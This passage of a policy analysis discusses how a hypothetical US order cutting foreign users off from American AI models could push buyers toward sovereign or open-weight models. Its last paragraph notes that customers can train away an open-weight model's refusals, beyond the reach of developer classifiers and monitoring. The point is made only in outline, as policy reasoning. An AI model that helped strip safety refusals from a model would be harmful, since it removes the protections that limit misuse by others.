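Customers can leave more easily than developers can. The June order showed that Washington could cut off any foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, regardless of the user's conduct or their own government's views. Four days later, a Fortune headline described a "global scramble for sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country controls itself. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign buyers might gradually move to domestic models, although he thought Europe had no real competitor to the American ones.

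France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral in January 2026, five months before the order, so it was not a response to the order. European governments were worried about dependence on American technology long before then, and an announcement in June or July may describe a plan that officials had written the year before.

Buyers can also turn to open-weight models, which they can download and keep running even if the developer or a foreign government objects. Use of these models was already growing before June, often for commercial reasons. Sacra notes that the American company behind the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that American hosting companies offer the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States. These companies, which had no reason to fear an order against foreigners, wanted lower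 costs and more control over the model. Foreign buyers want those things too.

Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of customers leaving en masse, but many foreign companies would prepare for another order without cancelling their contracts. A bank in Frankfurt could keep paying for Claude while it tests an open-weight model as a backup. Anthropic would lose no revenue at first, but by the reasoning of Clayton and colleagues, even a small independent source, if it is good enough, considerably weakens the American government's hold over the bank.

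The backup would probably have weaker safety restrictions. Anthropic can update a classifier, watch for misuse and withdraw a customer's access, but nobody can do that to a model on the customer's own machines, and the customer can train away many of its refusals. An order meant to stop foreigners from misusing a well-guarded model could therefore give more of them a reason to keep a model without those protections.
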